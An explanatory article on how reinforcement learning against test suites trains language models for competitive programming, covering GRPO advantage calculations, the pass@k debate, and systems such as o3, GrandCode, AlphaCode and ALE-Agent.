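Suppose the training set includes the shop problem, which asks for the longest run of days whose takings add up to zero. The model receives the problem statement and writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each word fragment at random, according to its probabilities. Some attempts use the slow method of trying every run of days. Others use a running total, and a few of those store it in 32 bits and fail on large inputs. The training software compiles the program at the end of each attempt and runs it on the tests in a sealed environment. A program that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0.

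Say that 4 of the 16 pass. The software now has to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt. A widely used method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The "policy" is the model's set of probabilities for what to write next, and "group-relative" means that the method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If an attempt has reward *r*, and the rewards in its group have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, its advantage is

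*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* is 4/16, or 0.25, and *s* is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The four positive advantages and the twelve negative ones sum to exactly zero.

For each attempt, the software then calculates the small change to every adjustable number in the model that would make that attempt more likely. It multiplies these changes by the attempt's advantage and averages the results over the group. Applying the averaged changes makes the attempts that passed more likely and those that failed less likely.

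This is a crude way to assign credit. Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the idea that solved the problem, and a good idea becomes less likely if a later typo breaks the program. The method works because useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and this difference adds up over thousands of groups.

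GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model. Once an update has raised or lowered a fragment's probability by a fixed share, such as 20 percent, pushing it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective any more. The original version also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, though some later developers leave this penalty out.

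The older standard method, PPO, needs a second neural network of similar size to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves much memory and computing. In its experiment, DeepSeek trained a network to score mathematical answers and used those scores as rewards. RLVR replaces that network with a direct check, which for programs is a set of tests.

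### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

When a share *p* of the group passes, the formula gives each pass an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each failure −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A single pass among 16 attempts gets +3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. The average size of the advantages across the group is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 1 when half the attempts pass, 0.48 when one in 16 passes, and zero when all or none pass.

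A model can learn from harder problems if the developer can run more attempts at each one. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, about 92 in 100 groups of eight attempts will contain no pass. With groups of 64, this falls to about 53 in 100.

While training Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, a model for contest problems, the developer found that the starting model already solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 training problems on every attempt. Those problems used computing time but taught the model nothing. As a model improves, it solves more problems on every attempt, so training has to move on to harder ones.

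In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tracked a model through training on 175 contest problems, which they sorted by how often it solved each one at first. The model improved fastest on problems with a moderate initial success rate and barely improved on the hardest. In a smaller run on four problems, its success rate on two of them rose from 15.6 and 22 percent to around 80 percent within 60 training steps. On a third it rose from 12 to 36.7 percent, but on the last it stayed at about 12.5 percent. A model therefore needs occasional passes to learn from a problem, but they do not guarantee that it will. The passing attempts at that last problem may have had too little in common for the model to build on.

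### Why a check sets no ceiling at human level

A model that imitated its fine-tuning examples perfectly would write like the people who wrote them and make the same mistakes. It might outperform most of those people by being more consistent, but supervised fine-tuning does not reward it for finding a better method than the one in the example.

A test suite gives that credit because it accepts any program that prints the right output in time, even one that uses a method no human has thought of. Somebody has to supply the expected outputs, but they don't need a good method to compute them. In the shop problem, the slow program can produce the outputs for short lists, and a model can train on those tests without ever seeing the running-total trick.

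The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which started from random play and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as a case where reinforcement learning has no explicit upper bound. In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, but a set of contest problems doesn't get harder. Once a model passes all of them every time, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from them. Heuristic problems stay useful for longer because a better score is usually still possible. To train a model past the human level on algorithm problems, a developer needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

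### OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what this kind of training did for OpenAI's own models. The researchers simulated Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended, using the full tests and the usual limits. GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, reached a rating of 808 (11th percentile), while the reasoning model o1 reached 1,673 (89th percentile).

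For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The resulting model, o1-ioi, had a rating of 1,807. Engineers then built a strategy around it by hand. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, a separately scored part of an IOI problem. It also wrote test inputs, and the engineers' software grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on them. The software then used a scoring formula, tuned on earlier olympiads, to rank the groups and choose what to submit. This strategy raised the rating to 2,214.

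At the olympiad, o1-ioi had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. It scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. This showed that the model had written solutions good enough for a gold medal, but they were not among the 50 selected for each problem.

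The next model, o3, had more reinforcement learning and no contest strategy designed by engineers. An early version reached 2,724 on Codeforces. By the rating formula, it should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 19 times in 20, even when o1-ioi uses its strategy. For each 2024 IOI problem, a later version wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computing. They scored 395.64 points, comfortably enough for gold. OpenAI ran this test after the event, whereas o1-ioi had competed live, but o3's training data ended before the olympiad, and a search of the data did not find the problems.

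OpenAI also noticed that o3 had learned to check its own solutions. When it was hard to tell whether a solution was right, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small random inputs and compared the outputs, as a careful problem setter does. No engineer had designed this step. The reward depended on the result, so o3 presumably learned to do this because attempts that included the check passed more often.

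These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not say how much training each model received, and the version of o3 in the IOI test also had newer data. The cleanest comparison is between o1 and o1-ioi, because OpenAI made o1-ioi by continuing to train o1. That training added 134 rating points, and the hand-built strategy then added another 407. But o3 beat this combined system without using the hand-built strategy, so a model can evidently learn in training much of what the engineers had supplied by hand.

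The Decoder reported that the strongest general-purpose model OpenAI used at the 2025 IOI had just earned a gold medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that OpenAI used it unchanged. The skills it learned by practicing on checkable problems evidently carried over from one kind of contest to another.

### Four days and 24,000 problems

Nous Research published its code and settings, so its smaller experiment is easier to inspect. Nous started from Qwen3-14B, an existing reasoning model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it for four days on 48 Nvidia B200 chips. The model made eight attempts at each problem. A program scored +1 if it passed every test, and −1 if it gave a wrong output, ran for more than 15 seconds or used more than 4 gigabytes of memory. Scoring a failure as −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because the GRPO formula subtracts the mean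 of the eight scores and divides by their standard deviation.

The developer tested the model on LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of 454 contest problems, after checking that none were in the training set. The share solved on the first attempt rose from 60.79 to 67.87 percent, but the trained model reached the higher score only when the developer doubled its reasoning limit from about 41,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the longest used in training. At 41,000 tokens, it scored 63.35 percent. Nous Research lists 60.79 percent for the original model at both limits, so more than half of the gain seems to come from the trained model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

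Setting the advantage to zero for attempts that reached the length limit before finishing, instead of counting them as failures, probably helped because it did not push the model to cut its reasoning short. Changing the algorithm made much less difference, with three variants of GRPO scoring within 0.3 points of one another at the shorter limit.

The developer, a former contest programmer, compared the model's progress with their own. By a very rough estimate, the training raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1,600–1,750 to 2,100–2,200. The same improvement had taken the developer nearly two years, between the ages of 14 and 16, but only about 1,000 problems. The model needed 24,000 problems and tried them repeatedly. A learner that needs this much practice can overtake people only where each attempt costs little to mark. One pass through the training set at eight attempts per problem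 produces 192,000 programs, more than anyone could pay human experts to mark.

### Choosing and ordering the problems

Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent studied which problems a model should practise on and in what order. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion adjustable numbers, on answers written by a stronger model. As a result, it often repeated the same approach or fell into loops.

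The reinforcement learning had two stages. The broad stage used about 9,000 problems with eight attempts each, mainly to make the model's attempts more varied. The hard stage began with the 175 problems in a version of LiveCodeBench and kept only the 72 that were hardest for the model, then 50, then 25. The model made 64 to 80 attempts at each problem in this stage so that rare successes could appear. The table gives first-attempt success in percent on recent contest problems that were not in the training data.

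| Training after fine-tuning | LeetCode (32 problems) | Codeforces (33 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| All 175 problems, easy ones included | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| The 9,000 problems only | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| The hard stage only | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| Both stages | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| Both stages, with 109 more hard problems | 67.8 | 18.8 |

The hard stage helped on Codeforces, where the problems are harder, but it made the model slightly worse on LeetCode unless the broad stage came first. The gains are less impressive as counts, since going from 11.5 to 18.2 percent on 33 problems means solving about six on average instead of four. But the pattern recurred on a much larger Tencent model, which has 389 billion adjustable numbers according to the 2026 conference version of *DRIVE*. That model's Codeforces score fell from 15.5 to 12.3 percent after the broad stage and rose to 19.4 percent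 after the hard one.

The collapse on LeetCode after training on all 175 problems is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues say the easy problems diluted the signal and made training unstable. But the set of 9,000 was not limited to hard problems either, and training on it caused no such collapse. Training repeatedly on a small set may have contributed.

In their smallest experiments, the model improved faster on one hard problem when it trained on three others as well than when it trained on that problem alone. Training on a single problem usually had almost no effect on the others, though learning a hard one could help with other hard ones. So skills do carry over between problems, but a model needs many different problems to gain much from this.

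### New ability or better odds?

A model's first-attempt score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve by luck. Researchers distinguish the two using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a model solves each of two test problems, A and B, in 2 percent of its attempts. Its pass@1, the usual measure, is 2 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, its chance of solving each one at least once is 1 − 0.98^256, so its pass@256 is about 99.4 percent. If training then raises its success rate to 90 percent on A but lowers it to zero on B, pass@1 rises to 45 percent, while pass@256 falls to 50 percent because the model can no longer solve B.

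DeepSeek had already seen a hint of this in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but it did not increase the share of questions that the model got right at least once in many attempts.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. Over 450 steps, its pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On 821 similar problems outside the training set, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent and pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent.

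Yue and colleagues obtained similar results for code. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the original model could solve 23 and the trained model 20, 19 of which the original could also solve. In mathematics, the original model also assigned fairly high probability to the reasoning that the trained model wrote. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms produced much the same outcome. Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger one, produced a model that solved more problems than the original at every *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR stays within the limits of the model it starts from.

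This is plausible because GRPO can reinforce only what the model has written. A program with its reasoning can run to thousands of fragments, and almost every random sequence of that length is gibberish, so the model finds passing programs only because pretraining has made sensible ones likely. But this limit applies to a single step. After each update, the model writes somewhat different attempts, which may include a success it would hardly ever have produced before. Experiments are needed to find out whether many small steps lead to anything new.

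### The reply to Yue and colleagues

A correct answer to a mathematics problem is imperfect evidence here, because the model may have guessed it. Answers in the American contest AIME, a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 percent chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. They had another language model check the reasoning several times and inspected doubtful cases by hand.

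The original 32-billion-parameter model again caught up with the trained one on the ordinary measure as *k* grew. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The effect was much smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which included many physics questions.

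Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the original model might have guessed its correct answers, and they read some of its reasoning themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems the model solved, five of the six clear cases included at least one sound argument. Guessing therefore cannot explain all of their result, though six problems are too few to show how much it explains.

Code is a better test, because a program is very unlikely to pass hundreds of tests by luck, and here the two groups disagree. Wen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on six versions of LiveCodeBench, and found that the trained model kept a clear lead on most of them, even at large *k*. A second trained model also kept its lead on the one version they tested it on, and that lead came entirely from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had used different trained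 models, so the disagreement probably comes from how developers trained each model. If so, RLVR does not necessarily narrow a model.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem on why rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning. It mainly assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that these are right 90 percent of the time, while the others are right 10 percent of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Sound attempts have an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. However, the theorem covers only the problems in the training set, and is compatible with the view that RLVR merely shifts probability towards solutions the model could already write.

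The effect stopped even on the training problems. In the researchers' own run of about 400 steps, the model learned to answer most problems correctly nearly every time, but typically only about 70 percent of the right answers came with sound reasoning. When every attempt at a problem reaches the right answer, all of them earn the same reward, so training no longer corrects the flawed reasoning in the other 30 percent.

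### Experiments from 2026

Researchers have since studied when RLVR widens a model's range and when it narrows it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch so that they knew all of its training data. They saved copies at intervals and applied reinforcement learning directly to them until the results levelled off. On school-level word problems, the very early copies' pass@1 rose from about 2 to 18 percent, although some runs did not improve at all. Pass@32 rose too. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell. They concluded that fine-tuning causes the narrowing.

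This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. The two results may be compatible, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while the original models studied by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The new experiment does show that the benefit of direct reinforcement learning depends heavily on the starting model. It helped less on harder competition mathematics, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased its benefit far more than making the model four times larger did.

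Cai and colleagues addressed groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they had the model try every problem up to 256 times. They then picked ten problems it could barely solve and ten slightly too hard for it, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to those twenty, and returned to ordinary GRPO. Across five starting models, ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average, while their procedure raised it by 9.8. Guessing can inflate pass@256 on the mathematics benchmarks they used, but it also inflates the original model's score. In this case, the ideas the model lacked came from the stronger model's solutions, and reinforcement learning helped it apply them more generally.

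*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in what the starting model can already do. If the model sometimes writes a complete solution, RLVR will mostly make that solution more frequent. If it has every necessary skill but never combines them, RLVR may teach it the combination, as long as a complete solution occasionally turns up. On the shop problem, for example, a model might know how to keep a running total and how to look up a value in a table but never have used the two together. If the model lacks one of the skills, it needs other training first.

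Qu tested this with artificial tasks on three small models. Some versions could reliably carry out each operation but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because no attempt combined the operations correctly. After these versions were given a modest number of worked examples that combined the operations, the same training produced large gains. Small models on artificial tasks are weak evidence about the systems that win contests, but the result follows directly from the GRPO formula, in which a group with no passes has no effect.

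Most of these experiments used small models and short training, and the leading companies train for much longer. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier study of prolonged training, ProRL, whose researchers suspected that other experiments had stopped before real exploration could begin. The ProRL researchers saw new patterns of reasoning emerge, but also some decline in pass@*k*. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that scores on coding tasks kept rising as reinforcement learning continued over several successive runs, each starting from a merger of earlier models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) likewise puts most of its emphasis on reinforcement learning, after only a short stage of fine-tuning. It also describes using extra computing for graders that separate good solutions from flawed ones where the tests only pass or fail them. The steadily rising scores show that further training still helped, but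 they are not enough to show whether the models gained new abilities or became more likely to find solutions they could already produce.

Becoming more likely to write solutions it can already produce can be enough for a model to win contests. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi scored at gold-medal level with 10,000 submissions per problem and like an average contestant with 50, so a more reliable version would have risen most of the way up the rankings. But o3 scored more with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000. It must have solved parts of the olympiad that o1-ioi had missed in thousands of attempts, which is hard to explain by reliability alone. Since o3 differed from o1-ioi in more than its reinforcement learning, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the new ability came from practice against tests and how much from what the model had read.

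## How checking helps during a contest

A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty can still earn the points if something can pick out the attempt that worked. OpenAI's o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each olympiad problem, but it left out some that were better than the 50 it submitted. Good checkers are therefore useful both for training a model and for choosing which of its attempts to submit during a contest.

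### Two hundred attempts at one problem

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem has an independent 2 percent chance of success. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent, so the batch contains at least one correct program about 98 percent of the time, and four on average. But an entrant who submits one of the 200 at random is still right only 2 percent of the time.

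If all 200 programs are run on tests that let through every correct program and 5 percent of the wrong ones, a typical batch leaves four correct programs and about ten wrong ones, the same proportion as in the earlier training example. Being allowed several submissions helps much more after this filtering. Ten random picks from the original 200 would include a correct program about 19 percent of the time. Ten picks from the 14 survivors would fail only if they were the ten wrong ones, which is one chance in 1,001. Even fairly weak tests can therefore let a model solve a problem almost every time when only 2 percent of its programs are correct.

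The 98 percent figure assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model share its blind spots. For example, a model could average 2 percent by solving one problem in 25 half the time and never solving the other 24. Then 200 attempts at every problem would solve 4 percent of the problems, not 98 percent. Fresh random choices make attempts at any one problem statistically independent, but nobody knows the success rate on a new problem in advance. If the model misreads the problem statement every time, the rate is zero and more attempts won't help.

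Any method that picks the most common answer also fails when enough programs share a mistake. Suppose six of the ten wrong survivors solve the shop problem correctly except that they keep the running total in 32 bits. On most inputs, these six agree with the four correct programs. On a list that makes the total wrap around, the six all print the same wrong answer and outvote the four.

### Tests made during the contest

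Entrants cannot see the judge's hidden tests before they submit, so a contest system has to build its own. The sample in the problem statement comes with its answer and can be run freely, but it catches only crude errors. In the shop problem, the program that tries every run of days and the 32-bit program would both pass the sample.

The slow program is more useful as a checker than as an entry. A contest system can run it and each fast candidate on short random lists and compare their answers, as careful problem setters and OpenAI's o3 do. The system can check whether a candidate is fast enough by timing it on a list of 200,000 days, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

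Long lists are harder to check because the slow program can't process them in reasonable time. For these, the system can compare the candidate programs' answers with one another. If two programs print different answers for the same legal input and the problem has only one right answer, at least one program is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. The system can then look for a shorter input on which they still disagree and use the slow program to check both answers.

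Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence that both are right than disagreement is that at least one is wrong. A model that takes "longest run" to mean the run with the most money in it may write a slow program and a fast one that agree on every test and are both wrong. Only the sample, which comes from the problem's author, might reveal the misunderstanding before the model submits.

### AlphaCode's million programs

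DeepMind's AlphaCode relied on selection far more than today's systems do, because its model was weak and did not reason at length before writing code. It wrote up to a million programs for a single problem, according to its developers' 2022 paper in *Science*. To make the programs differ, it wrote half in Python and half in C++ and randomly varied the topic and difficulty stated in the prompt.

AlphaCode first ran the programs on the samples in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99 percent of them. Thousands could still remain, but the developers had set a limit of ten submissions. So a second model, trained to write test inputs, generated new inputs without the correct outputs. AlphaCode grouped programs that gave identical outputs on these inputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. This avoided using several submissions on programs that behaved alike.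 It also favored correct programs, because they must all give the same outputs, while errors can produce many different ones.

*GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a much later system, puts AlphaCode's Codeforces rating at about 1,300, in the top 54 percent of competitors. Una_Shem, who told Codeforces users about AlphaCode on the day DeepMind announced it, gave the same rating. AlphaCode's success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs it generated, so each tenfold increase added only a few percentage points.

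A better model helped much more. AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile in 2023, and DeepMind reported that it needed only about 100 programs to match what the original AlphaCode had achieved with a million. Selection multiplies the model's existing success rate, and when that rate is very low, selection soon requires too many programs to be practical.

### GrandCode

GrandCode, from the DeepReinforce team, combines this kind of selection with reinforcement learning before and during the contest. Its main solver is a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 that the team trained further on contest problems. A small classifier sorts each problem into one of five difficulty levels. For an easy problem, the solver writes a batch of programs in parallel and the system tests them. Harder problems go through a longer process with three more modules.

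One of these is a smaller model that proposes hypotheses about the problem before anyone writes a full solution. In an example from Li and colleagues, it proposed that the answer to a Codeforces problem was the largest distance between the first and last appearance of any value. The same formula, applied to running totals, solves the shop problem. The system checks each guess against a slow program on small random inputs. If the results differ, the smaller model receives the counterexample and tries again. Only guesses that pass go to the main solver. On 200 test problems, training raised the share of first guesses that passed from 34 to 52 percent. The smaller model can also look up number sequences in an online encyclopedia and search the web, with a filter meant to block published solutions.

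Another module summarizes the solver's reasoning, which can exceed 100,000 tokens on a hard problem. The last module writes tests. Several language models suggest tricky inputs based on the problem statement, without access to the candidate programs. A validator removes illegal inputs, then the system runs all the candidates on the rest and keeps every input on which their outputs differ. A language model then describes what is special about each of these inputs and writes more like it.

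For problems with a known solution, the team also had language models compare that solution with a faulty candidate and look for inputs that would make the candidate fail. They used the successful cases to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write such inputs without a known solution, since there is none during a contest. GrandCode submits a program only after it has passed all the current tests.

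To check how good these tests were, Li and colleagues submitted one program that passed them for each of 50 Codeforces problems to the site. With the basic tests, 42 of the 50 programs also passed the official tests. After the team added the inputs on which candidates disagreed and the attacks on faulty programs, 48 did. If the problems in a nine-problem contest are treated as independent, this would raise the chance of having every first submission accepted from about 21 percent to about 69 percent.

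The system solved 48 of the 50 problems with its generated tests alone. It solved the last two by using the judge's rejections to write more tests and then submitting again, which contests allow with a penalty. When the judge returns "time limit exceeded", the system assumes that the program is probably correct but too slow. If that program is still faster than the simplest one, the system can use it to produce expected answers for inputs that the simplest program could not handle.

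#### Learning during the contest

When none of the first programs pass, GrandCode keeps training its solver on that one problem, adjusting only a small set of numbers added to the model. A program that fails to run, or gives a wrong answer on small inputs, scores 0. Otherwise, its score is its average speed-up over the slow program, counting 0.1 for any test where it runs out of time. The judge would give the same rejection message to a program that is five times too slow and one that is fifty times too slow, but this score shows that the first is closer to passing.

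Ordinary training optimizes the average score, but a contest entrant needs only one good program. GrandCode therefore ranks its attempts from best to worst and gives the attempt in place *j* a weight proportional to e^(−λ*j*). When λ is 0, all attempts count equally. When λ is 1 and there are four attempts, the best one gets 64 percent of the weight. The system gradually raises λ, shifting from improving its attempts in general to concentrating on the most promising ones.

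Li and colleagues also changed GRPO, the training method that compares attempts at the same problem, because a GrandCode attempt has several stages and one evaluation can take over a minute. Their version updates the model as soon as a stage earns a reward. When the final reward arrives, it applies a correction based on the final reward minus the earlier one. If an early program scores 0.8 but the finished attempt scores 0, the difference of −0.8 counteracts the earlier update.

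The team measured the effect of each step on 100 problems, 20 at each difficulty level.

| System | Solved (of 100) | Hardest level solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, the starting model | 64 | 4 |
| After more pretraining and fine-tuning, with summaries | 72 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 | 13 |
| With training on the problem at hand | 85 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 75 | 7 |

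Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning before the contest, which added nine problems. Training on the problem at hand added four. This second gain is less certain, because the difficulty-weighted score that Li and colleagues report rose by only 1.2 points at this step, although two more problems at the hardest level should alone have added 3.3.

### Three first places on Codeforces

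In March 2026 the team entered GrandCode in three consecutive Codeforces rounds and reported first place in all of them.

| | Round 1087 | Round 1088 | Round 1089 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 March | 28 March | 29 March |
| Division | 2 | 1 and 2 combined | 2 |
| Time allowed | 2 h | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 15 min |
| Time to finish all problems | 51 min | 1 h 41 min | 57 min |
| Separate score | 9,269 | 16,511 | 11,596 |
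| Joint score | 8,334 | 15,008 | 9,506 |

Division 2 is for lower-rated entrants. Stronger programmers can take part unofficially, but winning such a round is weak evidence that an entrant can beat the best programmers in the world. Round 1088 was open to everyone, and its leading entrants included some of the highest-rated people on the site. The claim to have beaten the top humans therefore rests mainly on one contest of two and a half hours.

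GrandCode has two scores because Codeforces gives more points for earlier solutions. The separate score adds up what each solution earned when GrandCode submitted it as soon as it was ready, apparently through several accounts. It leaves out some penalties for rejected submissions, which Li and colleagues consider small because no problem took more than four attempts. The joint score comes from a single account, so it is the fairer one to compare with a human's, and the team says it was enough for first place each time. It is 9 to 18 percent lower than the separate score because the team held back that account's submissions until the human entrants had nearly finished. Li and colleagues mention this delay right after noting that Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI and watches high-ranking accounts more closely.

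GrandCode's accounts do not appear in the organisers' published results for the first two rounds. The day after Round 1087, OtterZ (2026) put DrAsm first in a provisional list in *Codeforces Round 1087 (Div. 2) Announcement*. For Round 1088, Proof_by_QED (2026) listed turmax first and tourist second. Codeforces' own records also show turmax first, with all nine parts solved. The Round 1087 list includes unofficial entrants, so unofficial entry can't explain why GrandCode's accounts are missing from it. Codeforces most likely disqualified the accounts, though it does not seem to have commented publicly on GrandCode.

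The entries were also against the site's rules. In September 2024 MikeMirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, forbade entrants to get solutions by giving problem statements to an AI system. The rule applies to everyone in rated rounds, including out-of-competition participants. When a user objected that AI-written code would be almost impossible to detect, MikeMirzayanov conceded that an online contest cannot strictly enforce all its rules, but said he hoped most people would keep following them.

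By March 2026 the administrators had become tougher. In a post about a disputed ban, Vladosiya explained that they cannot see anyone's conversations with an AI, so absolute proof is impossible. They look for warning signs in the submissions, such as pointless renaming of variables or a sudden jump in speed, and believe that cheaters would otherwise overwhelm them. Under the announcement of Round 1088, one user praised the administrators for banning an account within 30 seconds of its solving the last problem. The account is not one that Li and colleagues name. Another user complained that AI had ruined the round.

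Other users had largely given up on policing. Um_nik, who had coordinated a round in September 2025, wrote that honest entrants would have to accept that some cheaters will use AI to solve problems. DNR estimated that in one top-division round, anybody who quickly passed the problems to GPT would have finished in the top four, and concluded that ratings no longer had much value. A commenter replied that this loss of value might stop the cheating by itself, because people have less reason to cheat for a less valuable rating.

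GrandCode's programs were still correct despite the rule-breaking, since the site's judge accepted them. But no independent observer could see how much computing the team used, what the web searches returned, or whether a person stepped in. OpenAI's win in the AtCoder finals four months later makes a result at this level believable. It is also much better evidence, because the organisers had invited the system and knew which entrant it was.

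### When the checker gives a score

In a heuristic contest, the scoring formula is public, so entrants can generate inputs, run a program on them and estimate its score. An AI system can compare thousands of versions this way without submitting any of them.

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent did this in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour event in December 2025. The problem was to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent's first submission, two hours in, put it in first place. It then traded the lead with yosupo, the eventual runner-up, and took the lead for good after about two and a half hours, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*.

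The agent had language models write many programs in parallel, ran them, summarized what had worked, and gave the summaries to the models for the next round. Its winning program first built a plan greedily, always taking the step that looked best at the time. A greedy method undervalues machines that can't yet produce anything, so the program credited them with a "virtual power" as if they were already running. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes keeps one that lowers the score. The probability of keeping a change that lowers the score by *d* is e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls over time. A change that loses 10 points is kept 37 percent of the time at a temperature of 10, but almost never at a temperature of 1. Accepting losses early lets the program escape from plans that no small change can improve. ALE-Agent also tried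 large changes that rebuilt much of the plan at once, and Sakana AI found that these contributed significantly to the final score.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good greedy method seemed to need insight from experiments. He found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs, and thought humans were still better at the greedy part. The agent made up for its weaker judgement by running and checking a very large number of trials, which led it to an annealing method he had not anticipated.

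ALE-Agent did so in a single contest, its first win. Its results over all its contests gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place among active users. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes an earlier version, which placed 154th and 21st in two contests with over 1,000 entrants each. On 40 old problems, ordinary models that kept revising a solution for four hours did about as well as the median human, while ALE-Agent reached the top 6.8 percent. But it struggled in two-week contests, where people also have time for many trials, and on problems that did not suit simulated annealing.

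When a system chooses the program with the highest score, part of that score may be luck. Suppose that 1,000 programs are equally good, and that random variation in the test inputs gives each program's average score a typical error of 1 percent. The top-scoring program will then appear about 3 percent better than it is. A careful system retests its leading candidates on new inputs, as AtCoder does with everyone's last submission after its finals.

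AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same kind of search outside contests. The user must supply a starting program and a second program that scores any replacement. AlphaEvolve stores the scored programs, has Google's Gemini models modify some of the better ones, and scores the results, so good changes accumulate over many rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Google also used it to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Both tasks could be scored reliably, the first with algebra and the second with simulated workloads.

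### Unequal computing power

To win, ALE-Agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about one every three seconds for four hours. This cost about $1,300, including roughly $1,000 in fees to the model companies. Sakana AI had earlier estimated that a person can revise a program at most a dozen times in a contest of that length, while its agent generates hundreds or thousands of candidates.

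This comparison isn't a like-for-like measure of who reasons better. A human finalist would also do much better with a thousand assistants to try out every idea and report which ones raised the score. Contest organisers normally limit such advantages. The ICPC, for example, restricts teams to three people sharing one computer.

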